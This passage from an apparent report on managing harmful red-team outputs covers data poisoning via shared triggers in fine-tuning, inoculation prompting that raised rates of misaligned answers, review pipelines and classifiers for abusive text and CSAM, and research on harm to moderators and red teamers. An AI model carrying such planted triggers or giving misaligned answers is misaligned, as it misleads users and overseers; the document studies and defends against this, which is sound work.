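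Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression as the explanation. In it, a is how strongly the model connects German with the task of writing numbers, and b is how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. In the first batch the task and the name always occur together, so fitting the data only requires a + b to be high. Training tends to put the weight on the task, so the German doesn't appear when someone asks Michael's model for a short story. The ordinary lists contain the task without the German, which pushes a towards zero, so b has to rise.

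The experiments used small models with 4 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and covered only fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a finished model. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and a shared trigger. It was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, and weaker when the data was unrelated. A few leaked test transcripts among billions of web pages don't meet these conditions, so the study isn't evidence that they plant hidden behaviour.

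A fine-tuning set that an engineer builds from the company's own logs comes much closer. The transcripts all have the same format, some contain harmful answers, and those may share a feature such as the opening instruction of one red-team campaign. The company should test a model trained on the final mixture and include prompts that contain that feature.

### Training on harmful transcripts deliberately

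Developers have good reasons to train on some of this material. A filter that blocks weapon instructions has to learn from examples of them, and a model learns to resist attacks by training on examples of attacks. A company that locked away all 900 abusive texts would have to pay people to write new ones, which would expose more people to abuse.

The objection is sound, but it justifies less access than leaving the logs open to the training team. To teach a model to refuse, the company needs the attack prompts paired with good answers, so the harmful outputs can stay in the store. Training a filter does require the harmful outputs, but the filter can be a separate model that returns only a score. In either case, someone should approve each copy for a specific purpose and record the approval. None of this applies to the two images that appear to show a child.

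The company also has to keep some attacks out of training, or its next test will measure what the model has memorized. It should split the material by method of attack, because rewordings of the same attack are nearly the same test question. If the 900 texts came from 30 methods, it could train on the texts from 24 methods and keep those from the other six for testing.

Training on harmful material can have side effects even when developers use it carefully. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues tried this with 970 examples. When all of them showed a model cheating on minor tasks, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the same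 instruction, about the same as before training. When only a fifth showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate barely changed under an ordinary instruction, so a developer who tested only with ordinary instructions would have missed the increase.

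## Reviewing and labelling with less exposure

Somebody has to decide which of the 900 flagged texts really are abusive, because filters and refusal training require labelled examples and the company's results must include a count. The obvious method is to have two people read every text. Tools can spare them most of that reading, but the tools make mistakes, and some popular ones may not protect the reader at all.

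### A review pipeline

A good pipeline runs the automatic checks first, so that people see only what those checks couldn't settle.

1. **Match against known files.** Software computes a hash of each image and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends lists from NCMEC, which now include AI-generated CSAM, and Meta's matching tool PDQ. PDQ produces a 256-bit hash that changes only slightly when someone resizes the picture, so the software counts how many bits differ. Nobody has to look at a match before isolating it. A strict limit on differing bits misses altered copies, and a loose one causes false alarms, as in Amazon's scans. Generated images are usually new, so this step mainly catches pictures that testers uploaded.

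2. **Score what is new.** A classifier estimates how likely each remaining item is to be prohibited. People still see nothing. A low threshold sends them harmless items later, and a high one lets harmful items through. Any image above the CSAM threshold leaves the pipeline here and goes to the named person under the legal procedure.

3. **Grade against the written rules.** An AI grader compares each text with the test's definitions and records a category and a severity. It can mistake a quotation or a refusal for abuse. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its general-purpose classifier, warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag.

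4. **Describe the text neutrally.** The grader writes one line, such as "threat of violence against a religious group, two sentences, no named person". In a clear case, the reviewer needs to see only this. The description may leave out the phrase that would change the label, and if the grader misread the text, the description will repeat the mistake. For technical answers it should give the topic and nothing more.

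5. **Decide.** A reviewer accepts the description or opens the original, then records a label. The screen should hide the grader's score until then, because people tend to defer to a machine's verdict. Tired reviewers make slips, and vague rules lead careful reviewers to different answers.

6. **Get a second opinion on a sample.** Another reviewer reads the original wording of a random share of the texts, without seeing the earlier label. The sample has to include texts that the first reviewer settled from the description alone, or nobody will find out how often the descriptions mislead.

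7. **Hear appeals.** On a social network, the user who wrote a post can appeal against its removal. In a safety test, the person who objects is more likely to be an engineer who thinks the count is unfair to the model. A third reviewer then reads the disputed texts. Engineers have little reason to dispute a label of "harmless", so appeals alone will push the reported failure rate down. The third reviewer should therefore also reread some undisputed "harmless" labels.

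Small teams can do much of this in ROOST's tool Coop, which also supports hash matching, outside classifiers and appeals.

### Precision, recall and what people end up reading

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful items that the tool flags. Suppose the company's 20,000 outputs contain 960 abusive texts, and the grader flags 900 texts as abusive, of which 720 are. Its precision is 720/900, or 80%, and its recall is 720/960, or 75%. Reviewers open 180 harmless texts unnecessarily and never see 240 abusive ones.

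If H is the number of harmful items, R the recall and P the precision, the number of items that people have to open is H × R / P. Here that is 960 × 0.75 / 0.80 = 900. A grader with 96% precision and the same recall would cut the queue to 750. The 150 items removed would all be harmless, so reviewers would still read the same 720 abusive texts. Higher precision therefore saves time but spares people little distress. Higher recall adds to the distress, since somebody has to read each extra abusive text the grader flags, unless a machine makes the final decision.

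Precision also depends on how common the harm is. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, but only 8% when one item in 1,000 is harmful. A team therefore can't plan its reviewers' hours from a vendor's precision figure unless it knows what share of the vendor's test material was harmful.

Recall is harder to measure, because the missed texts are among the outputs that nobody flagged. Reading a random 300 of the company's 19,000 unflagged outputs would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. If four turned out to be abusive, the best estimate would be about 250 missed texts in total, but the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 640. The sample is still worth reading, and most of it is harmless.

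### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI's CSAM image classifier, released in November 2026, illustrates the benefits and limits of higher precision. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

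Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including about the same 100. The abusive share rises from 10% to 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers avoid 480 false alarms but still see 100 abusive images. The new classifier helps them only if their employer lets the workload fall. If the employer keeps a daily quota of 500 images, each reviewer will see about 96 abusive images a day instead of 50.

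Three partners also tried the classifier, and their results measure different things. Reviewers at fal, a platform for running image and video models, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This figure is the classifier's precision at a strict threshold and doesn't show how much it missed. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this is a recall figure and doesn't show how many false alarms it raised. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's banning policy as well as the classifier.

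The classifier's most serious known weakness is uneven detection across racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that in OpenAI's evaluation, its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. They note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the cause is still unclear.

ROOST adds that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* argues that a team can't build adequate safeguards around a system if it doesn't understand the system's gaps. The company could add a separate check for nudity combined with apparent youth, and isolate an image if either tool flags it. This would miss fewer images but produce more false alarms.

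OpenAI offers the classifier free to approved organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. It runs on OpenAI's servers, so every image a team screens goes to another company. The team should get legal advice on this before the test. Nobody should use the service for a second opinion on an image that a reviewer has already recognised as apparent CSAM.

### How far AI graders agree with people

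For text, AI graders agree with people well, but not well enough to replace human reviewers. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao et al., 2024), three experts labelled 300 model answers. The best AI grader matched the experts' majority label on 90.7% of the answers, while the experts agreed with one another on about 95%. The grader missed 5.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless ones.

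Over a third of those answers were harmful, and the grader's flags would be less reliable in a test where harmful outputs were rarer. With 20,000 outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, the same error rates would produce 945 correct flags and about 2,200 false ones. Reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless text, even though the grader agreed with people nine times out of ten.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares six models on two sets of text that people had labelled. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), all fell between 76% and 83%. For every 1,000 harmful texts, a grader with 80% precision and recall would miss 200 and wrongly flag 200 harmless ones. GPT-5, a much more capable general model, did about as well as small models trained specifically to apply a written policy.

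These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But no grader can fully match labels that people dispute, so part of the remaining gap may come from the labels.

The same OpenAI report found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform its models that read a policy directly. Someone has to read the text to make those labels, so the classifiers reduce exposure for later reviewers only after earlier ones have read the material. OpenAI also trains an internal grader, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when it matches experts' judgments. A grader trained this way can learn the experts' blind spots, which makes it a weaker check on them than an outsider would be.

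Average scores also don't show which kinds of text a grader gets wrong. The weak grader in Wan and colleagues' comparison, for example, mistook refusals for harm. Before a test, a team should try its grader on a few dozen refusals, quotations, pieces of fiction and disguised insults, and record the errors for each kind separately.

### Greyscale, blurring and warnings

When someone has to look at harmful material, the software can change how it appears. Most of the research on this concerns images. The best evidence from working moderators is still a 2019 experiment at Google, reported in Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. Moderators reviewed unaltered images from live queues for two weeks, then spent two weeks with either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people). They could restore the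 colour or remove the blur when they needed to.

The moderators reported more positive feelings with greyscale and fewer with blurring, which they found frustrating. Neither tool changed their negative feelings. With greyscale, they still flagged the most violent images effectively. The study compared each group only with its own previous two weeks, so a change in the images or the novelty of the tool might explain some of the difference.

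In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) considered it more promising to give people finer control over the blur. They assigned about 100 online workers to each of six designs, and each worker labelled three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. One design showed the original images, two used a fixed blur, either medium or strong, and three let workers reduce a strong blur by moving a slider, clicking on part of the image or hovering over it.

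Medium fixed blur reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and strong fixed blur by 27. Accuracy with the adjustable designs didn't differ significantly from accuracy with the originals. Workers with the slider also reported more positive feelings afterwards than those who saw the originals. The study has two important limits. Nine images are far fewer than a reviewer sees in a day, and Das and colleagues had removed any image that was hard to categorise. Those images most need a human reviewer, and people are most likely to remove the blur when viewing them.

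Psychologists in Australia reached a less encouraging result in two experiments published in March 2026. In the first, they showed 309 online participants 32 images, most of them disturbing, and randomly assigned each person to see them in greyscale, with a fixed blur or unchanged. They measured mood and anxiety before and after the viewing, then had participants read science articles for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Neither greyscale nor blurring made a significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories.

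In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose the unchanged images, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose greyscale or blur did no better, although most of them believed it had helped. They rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the protection. The psychologists suspect that people fill in what they can't see, since participants with blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the details.

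Accuracy was almost the same in every format, at about 13.5 correct out of 14 clear violations. That comparison is weak, though, because the psychologists had excluded anyone who got more than three wrong, which would have removed anyone who did badly because of the blurring.

These experiments support offering greyscale and adjustable blur as options, because they cost little and some people prefer them. The experiments don't justify giving a reviewer more images or longer hours on the grounds that the tool makes the work safe. A mental technique did no better. *No evidence of protection* found that imagining bulletproof glass did not reduce psychological harm in content moderation.

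Sound should be off until the reviewer turns it on, as *Moderation tooling design*, a guide on the personal website vale.rocks, recommends. Facebook has let its moderators mute sound since 2019, and Das and colleagues note that moderators there could sometimes decide from the accompanying text alone. Small previews can also limit exposure, since a thumbnail is often enough to recognise a duplicate or a harmless landscape. There is little direct evidence on whether small previews reduce distress. The software should show thumbnails one at a time, because a page of 40 exposes the reviewer to all of them at once.

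Warnings alone probably don't make the material less upsetting. A 2023 meta-analysis of 12 studies of trigger and content warnings, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, found that warnings didn't change how distressed people felt when they saw the material and made them more anxious beforehand. Few of the people in such studies review abuse for a living. A warning is more useful to a reviewer who can act on it, for example by passing a threat against their own ethnic group to a colleague.

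The visual tools do little to protect people reading the company's 900 texts. The harm in a threat comes from its meaning, and a reader can't judge the meaning of words too blurred to read. Researchers have studied ways to modify text far less than ways to modify images. The short neutral description is the closest equivalent, and it needs the same kind of trial before anyone relies on it to protect readers.

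### The hours for 900 texts

If two people each read all 900 texts at 30 seconds per text, they spend 15 hours in total. If one person reads them all and another rereads a random 10%, the total falls to 8.25 hours, which saves 6.75 hours of exposure.

The drawback is that more mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose each reader mislabels 5% of texts, and that the readers' mistakes are independent. One reader then makes about 45 mistakes in the 900 texts. If a second reader labels every text, a mistake goes unnoticed only when both readers make it, which happens with about two texts (900 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the second reader labels only the 10% sample, they see four or five of the 45 mistakes and notice nearly all of those, but about 41 go unnoticed.

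The company can do better by choosing which texts get a second reading. It could run a different AI grader over all 900 and send the second reader only the texts on which that grader and the first reader disagree. If the grader is wrong on 10% of the texts, independently of the first reader, they will disagree on 126. Four or five of the first reader's mistakes will go undetected because the grader makes them too, and about two more because the second reader repeats them.

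| Method | Readings | Hours | Hidden mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every text | 1,800 | 15 | about 2 |
| One reader; second reading of a random 10% | 990 | 8.25 | about 41 |
| One reader; second reading where an AI grader disagrees | 1,026 | 8.55 | 6 or 7 |

The hours exclude time for settling disagreements. Two full readings would produce about 86 disagreements, and having a third person read each disputed item would add roughly 40 minutes.

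The last method depends heavily on the reader and the grader making mistakes independently. If an ambiguous rule misleads both in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label. Two human readers have this problem too, especially if the same person trained them. A second reading of a random 10% of the texts on which the reader and grader agree would add about 40 minutes and show whether they share mistakes.

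The random sample also gives the company a rough estimate of its labelling error rate. If the true rate were 5%, the two readers would disagree on about nine of the 90 sampled texts, but nine disagreements would also be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

How accurate the labels need to be depends on what the company will do with them. Forty-one wrong labels could change the reported failure rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the less careful method is good enough for a headline figure. If the company only wants to know how many of the 900 texts are actually abusive, one person could read a random 300 in two and a half hours and estimate the share to within about four or five percentage points. Labels that will train a filter deserve the more careful method, because the filter may learn the mistakes. The two experts' readings of the technical answers are a poor place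 to save time, because one missed answer could matter more than all 900 texts.

### What automation leaves for people

The simplest argument for automation is that software can't be traumatised. Das and colleagues observe that content moderation seems an obvious candidate for this reason, but it still needs people to make difficult judgments and label training data. Even mild material can affect labellers. The same paper cites a project in which people who labelled news articles for a fairly harmless purpose reported nightmares.

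The counterargument is that automation removes the easy items and leaves people with the worst and most ambiguous ones. Suppose 90 of the company's 900 texts are severe threats. An AI grader labels 700 of the milder texts and sends people the other 200, including all 90 threats. The severe share of the reviewer's queue rises from 10% to 45%, and the reviewer still reads every threat. Difficult texts also take longer. At two minutes each, the 200 texts take six hours and 40 minutes, compared with seven and a half hours to read all 900 once at the original pace, so the grader saves only 50 minutes.

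This objection is correct about many review systems, but a safety test can avoid much of the problem. Severe texts are not always ambiguous, and a graphic, explicit threat may be the easiest text of all to label. The company could let the grader label the severe, clear cases, have a person check ten of them, and send the ambiguous texts to human reviewers.

A tester can also leave some cases undecided, whereas a social network must either remove a post or leave it up. If 60 texts remain disputed after one careful reading, the company can report its failure rate as a range, counting them first as harmless and then as abusive. With 20,000 attempts, the range would span only 0.3 percentage points, so making more people read those 60 texts would add very little precision.

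## What is known about harm to moderators and red teamers

Psychologists know more about content moderators, who decide which posts, pictures and videos may stay on a website, than about red teamers, who test AI models. But *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few scientific studies of moderators' wellbeing, all very recent, and little agreement on what such studies should measure. Because there is even less research on red teamers, much of the case that their work harms them rests on comparisons with moderators, soldiers and other workers.

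### Surveys of content moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports one of the first large surveys of moderators. It used the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week. Of the 188 moderators who completed it, 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 53.0% scored above the cutoff that separates clinical from non-clinical groups.

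*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly cites the survey as finding moderate to severe distress in 93.1% of moderators. That figure includes everyone who scored outside the healthy range, even people with low or mild distress.

In a survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering) than those who saw it less than once a month. Neither link was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good working environment protects moderators. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that distress also made moderators find their colleagues less supportive and feel guiltier about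 breaks.

Spence and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and social media, so the response rate is unknown, and moderators who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) largely avoided this problem by surveying one international company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Moderate to severe distress was less common there, at 24.4% of respondents. The rate among all the company's moderators would be about 20% if none of the 40 or so who didn't answer were in that range, and about 40% if all of them were.

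These rates are high, but not extraordinary. Spence and DeMarco cite an earlier study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. The link with exposure appeared again, as moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point scale than colleagues who saw it less often. Yet half of those who had moved into moderation from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. They may have found customer support worse, and the company also gave its moderators a wellbeing service designed for them.

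### When a clinician asks the questions

A high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two can differ for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a terrible experience keeps returning in memories or nightmares and the person avoids reminders of it. Since 2013, the official US psychiatric manual has accepted repeated on-screen exposure to the details of terrible events as a possible cause of PTSD, but only if the exposure is part of the person's job.

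Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On the questionnaires, 25.9% scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5% for probable depression. They then studied 19 moderators near Seattle alongside 26 people who labelled ordinary data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed the disorder in only one.

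The interviewers found one case of PTSD among 19 moderators. That result is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 26%, so it doesn't show that PTSD is rare among moderators. The interviews do suggest that questionnaires overstate the rate of illness. About 15% of the comparison workers also scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, and the interviewers diagnosed none of them.

The study reports a very large difference in PTSD severity between the two groups, but the scoring method makes it less impressive than it looks. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators qualified because of their work, but only one of the 26 comparison workers did, so the other 25 appear to have automatically scored zero.

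The evidence on depression is also mixed. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and no comparison workers, the basis for the paper's statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have one. Eleven of the 19 moderators had met the criteria for major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the groups no longer differed on depression. The comparison workers had more alcohol problems at the start.

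Hours spent on distressing material didn't predict symptoms in either sample, but most of these moderators spent about two to four hours a day on it, probably because employers had set limits. Spence's surveys, which did find a link between exposure and symptoms, compared daily exposure with rare exposure, a much larger difference. The most likely explanation is that seeing this material every day is worse than seeing it occasionally, while the difference between two hours and four is too small for studies of this size to detect.

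The strongest predictor of symptoms was how often people had thoughts such as "I am a failure". Such thoughts are also a common part of depression, so we can't learn much about the work from this finding.

### The people whom surveys miss

Nearly all these surveys cover only people who still have the job. Suppose that 100 people start as moderators and 30 become seriously distressed. If half of those 30 leave within a year, along with seven of the other 70, a survey of the 78 who remain will include 15 distressed people, or 19%, even though 30% of the original group became distressed.

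The longest follow-up study, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs during a resilience training programme. Secondary traumatic stress hardly changed between the first three months in the job and the second year, and burnout rose slightly. Only 131 people supplied data at the last stage, and it is unclear whether the others had left, declined to answer or started too late to reach it.

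The 131 people who supplied all three measurements started with an average secondary stress score of 20.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Judging from the published averages, the other 180 must have started at about 21.8. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the more distressed people tended to drop out.

TaskUs also selects its moderators with a psychological test before hiring them. Every participant had access to the training, so there was no comparison group, and nobody can tell whether the programme prevented harm or these people would have coped anyway. Everyone who wrote the study works for TaskUs, although in a separate team from the one that ran the programme.

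Employers have much control over this research. The company in Spence and DeMarco's study distributed the survey itself and doesn't want the data shared. Microsoft paid for the work by Gauthier and colleagues, who state that the company had no role in the design or analysis. A company that treats its moderators badly has little reason to let psychologists study them, so the published studies may describe the better employers. None of these studies measured participants' distress before their first day, so they can't show how much of it the job caused.

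### Diagnoses and court cases

Court cases can include people who have left the job, but this evidence has its own selection problem. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit by current and former moderators. Each could receive at least $1,000 without proving injury, and those with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim more. Facebook denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a judgment on whether the work had harmed anyone. The settlement shows that Facebook was willing to pay to end the claims, which is weak evidence about how common the harm was.

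The evidence from Kenya is more direct. A group of 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and Sama, the contractor that had employed them in Nairobi. In December 2024 their lawyers filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed PTSD in more than 140. He rated the symptoms as severe or extremely severe in 81%, in most cases at least a year after the person had left the job.

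These clinical diagnoses cover people whom workplace surveys miss, and they suggest that the harm can last. But everyone examined was suing and had volunteered for the examination, and one doctor made all the diagnoses for use in court. They therefore can't be used to estimate how common these illnesses are among moderators in general. When the lawyers filed the reports, the courts had not yet ruled on whether the work had caused the illnesses. Kenya's Court of Appeal had decided three months earlier only that Meta could face trial in the country.

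A court in Spain ruled that one moderator's mental illness came from the work, a case Spence and DeMarco mention. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report by clinicians in Barcelona, describes one moderator with PTSD. These cases and the Kenyan diagnoses make it hard to argue that moderation never causes serious illness, but how often it does is unknown.

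### Playing the offender

Red teamers review harmful material, as moderators do, but they also have to think like someone who wants to produce it. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labor. The tester plays a malicious user, works out what harm such a person might want, gets the model to produce it, records the result and starts again. In the running example, a red teamer wrote the prompts and steered the conversations that led to the 900 abusive texts, which a moderator would only have read.

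Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in producing harmful material can injure people differently from viewing it. They start from moral injury. A tester who writes racist arguments, for example, may know that the purpose is good and still feel ashamed of being able to write them.

They support this with studies of people who did real harm. US veterans who had killed someone in war reported more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. This adjustment is an attempt to separate the effect of killing from the effect of seeing violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of anxiety and depression and report intrusive thoughts.

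Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming can be stressful even though the red teamer hurts nobody. They cite a 2006 experiment in which Mel Slater and colleagues used virtual reality to repeat Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. In Milgram's study, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers, and the volunteers didn't know the shocks were fake. Slater's 34 volunteers knew that the woman receiving the shocks was a computer character. They still showed physical signs of stress as they shocked her, though less so in a group who communicated with her only by text.

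The veterans had killed a real person, so we can infer little from their symptoms about how badly writing a prompt might affect someone. Their symptoms support only the narrower point that taking part in something can add to the effect of witnessing it. Slaughterhouse workers are a weaker comparison, because they also cause real deaths and often have low pay and a high risk of injury, either of which could contribute to depression.

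The virtual experiment is the closest comparison of the three because everyone involved knew that the victim was artificial. It shows that this knowledge doesn't fully prevent stress, but it measured stress during one session, not an injury that lasts for months. The character also complained and asked to stop, whereas a chatbot that writes a racist joke on request shows no sign of suffering. The comparison therefore fits a tester who has the model play a victim better than one who asks it for a list of slurs.

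Moral injury also depends on what the tester believes about the work. A tester who sees an attack as protecting future users may not feel they have broken their own moral rules. These beliefs can vary from person to person, so researchers need to ask testers about them directly.

### What red teamers report

The most cited direct evidence is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which studied moderators, data labellers and red teamers in the summer of 2023. It surveyed 67 people, interviewed 22 and tested its recommendations in workshops with 14. Only nine of the survey respondents did any red teaming, and only four of them did it exclusively. Seven of the interviewees did red teaming.

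Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and a new wariness in daily life. One participant could no longer watch films or listen to podcasts that involved violence or crimes against children. One tester had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were better at red teaming a model could feel worse about themselves for making it produce something harmful. This finding is the clearest sign that testers may suffer moral injury, although it comes from a handful of interviews.

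The survey responses were milder than the quotations. Participants rated their sleep between fair and good on average and said nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with longer weekly exposure and among those who worked longer without a break. These links accounted for only about 13% and 18% of the variation in participants' sleep. They were measured across the whole group, most of whom were moderators.

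Pendse and colleagues, citing interviews by Zhang, report moral injury, poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance among red teamers. *AURA* lists the same four effects in almost the same words, but for content workers of every kind. The two papers share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, and probably rely on the same evidence, so they don't independently confirm these effects.

Pendse and colleagues also cite published accounts by testers. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, for example, wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that red teaming AI takes "a deep emotional toll". Pendse and colleagues also quote Gillespie and colleagues, who describe the work as deliberately acting against one's own morals. These accounts help explain how the work might harm testers, but they don't show how many are harmed.

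By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, were largely positive when asked how the tasks made them feel. They were online workers attacking a text chatbot, and many enjoyed the work and liked the idea of making AI safer. The testers could choose their own topics and avoid whatever they found too upsetting. About 50 of the roughly 300 testers wrote some 80% of the attacks, which suggests that the people who liked the task kept coming back.

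### Before and after 45 minutes

Unlike the earlier studies, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured red teamers immediately before and after a session. The participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini insult people like themselves, and judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

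Distress rose sharply among the 20 participants. The average increase was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, around 17 participants would have felt worse. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount. Participants also thought less of their group's standing, although their opinion of themselves didn't change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt shame or a sense that their future might not turn out well.

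Many of the same people valued the experience. Their positive feelings stayed level, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. One felt both hurt by the answers and proud of a successful attack. Some were relieved when an attack failed because they felt the model had defended them. But a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make the model call them inferior. This fits the idea of interactional labor well, since the attempt itself caused the harm.

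The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise in negative feelings could come from doing any frustrating task or from thinking about past discrimination for 45 minutes. Participants who found the task more frustrating did have a larger increase. The insults were also personal, so the result is a poor guide to how someone feels when generating abuse about a group they don't belong to.

In other ways the study probably understates the risk. Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. They also didn't measure distress after the session ended. Nobody came forward afterwards with lasting distress, but the study doesn't show whether the effect had gone by the next morning or whether it would build up over 50 sessions.

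### Why the findings differ

The three sets of testers did quite different work.

| | Anthropic's testers, 2022 | Kim and colleagues | Red teamers in *AURA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Text on topics they chose | Text insulting their own group | Mostly text and images, some of it extreme |
| Time | Paid tasks they could stop doing | One 45-minute session | Typically 15 hours a week |
| Position | Online workers | Screened volunteers | Employees and contractors |
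| Effect | Mostly positive feelings | More distress, with pride | Guilt and self-blame in some |

Choice plausibly explains much of the difference. Anthropic's testers could avoid a subject or stop altogether, while employees with a release date to meet often can't. But unhappy testers could also leave before answering the questions, which may partly explain the positive results.

How closely testers identify with what they write may also affect how much it harms them. One red teamer in *AURA* liked working from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of a tool that helps testers attack a model through invented characters, practitioners felt more distance when they described a character in the third person than when they spoke as the character. Both observations fit the argument that authorship contributes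 to the harm, though neither comes from a controlled test.

The severity of the material and the time spent on it may matter too. Eight of the nine red teamers in *AURA* dealt with hate speech and eight with self-harm, somewhat higher shares than in the whole sample. But they worked for a median of 1.5 hours a day without a break, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. If time were all that mattered, red teamers should have been better off than moderators, but the study had too few red teamers to check.

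Low pay and insecure jobs probably make the harm worse, but they don't fully explain it. Most of the international moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed earned $30,000 a year or less, while most of the US moderators earned at least $90,000. Yet the two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD, 25.9% among international moderators and 26.3% among US moderators. This comparison is rough, because living costs differ greatly between these countries and the US group had only 19 people. Job insecurity also seems an incomplete explanation, since over three-quarters of the people in the *AURA* survey were full-time employees.

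People with the same job title can also work in very different conditions. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including company engineers, outsourced testers and government interns. More than half had under a year's experience. Ren, Cheon and Li identified the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers as one problem that organisations create. An outsourced tester with so little experience may find it much harder to refuse a task than a senior researcher does.

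Finally, the studies measured different things. Anthropic asked how the tasks felt, Kim and colleagues measured the change over an hour or so, and *AURA* asked people to look back on their jobs. All three results could be true of the same tester, who might enjoy a session, feel hurt by it and sleep badly a month later.

### Does a recipe harm its reader?

None of these studies separately covered people who read dangerous technical instructions, such as the experts who judge the company's 80 answers. There are good reasons to expect less trauma among them. The psychiatric definition of PTSD requires "aversive details" of a traumatic event, and directions for making a toxic gas usually don't describe an event or a victim. The directions may also look to a chemist much like any other procedure.

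Text can still be harmful without pictures, though. Kim's participants worked entirely with text. Among the international moderators in Gauthier's study who had experienced a qualifying trauma, those who tended to think in vivid mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms, but the smaller US sample didn't show this link. An expert who can picture what a poison does to a body may therefore react more strongly to a recipe for it than a beginner would.

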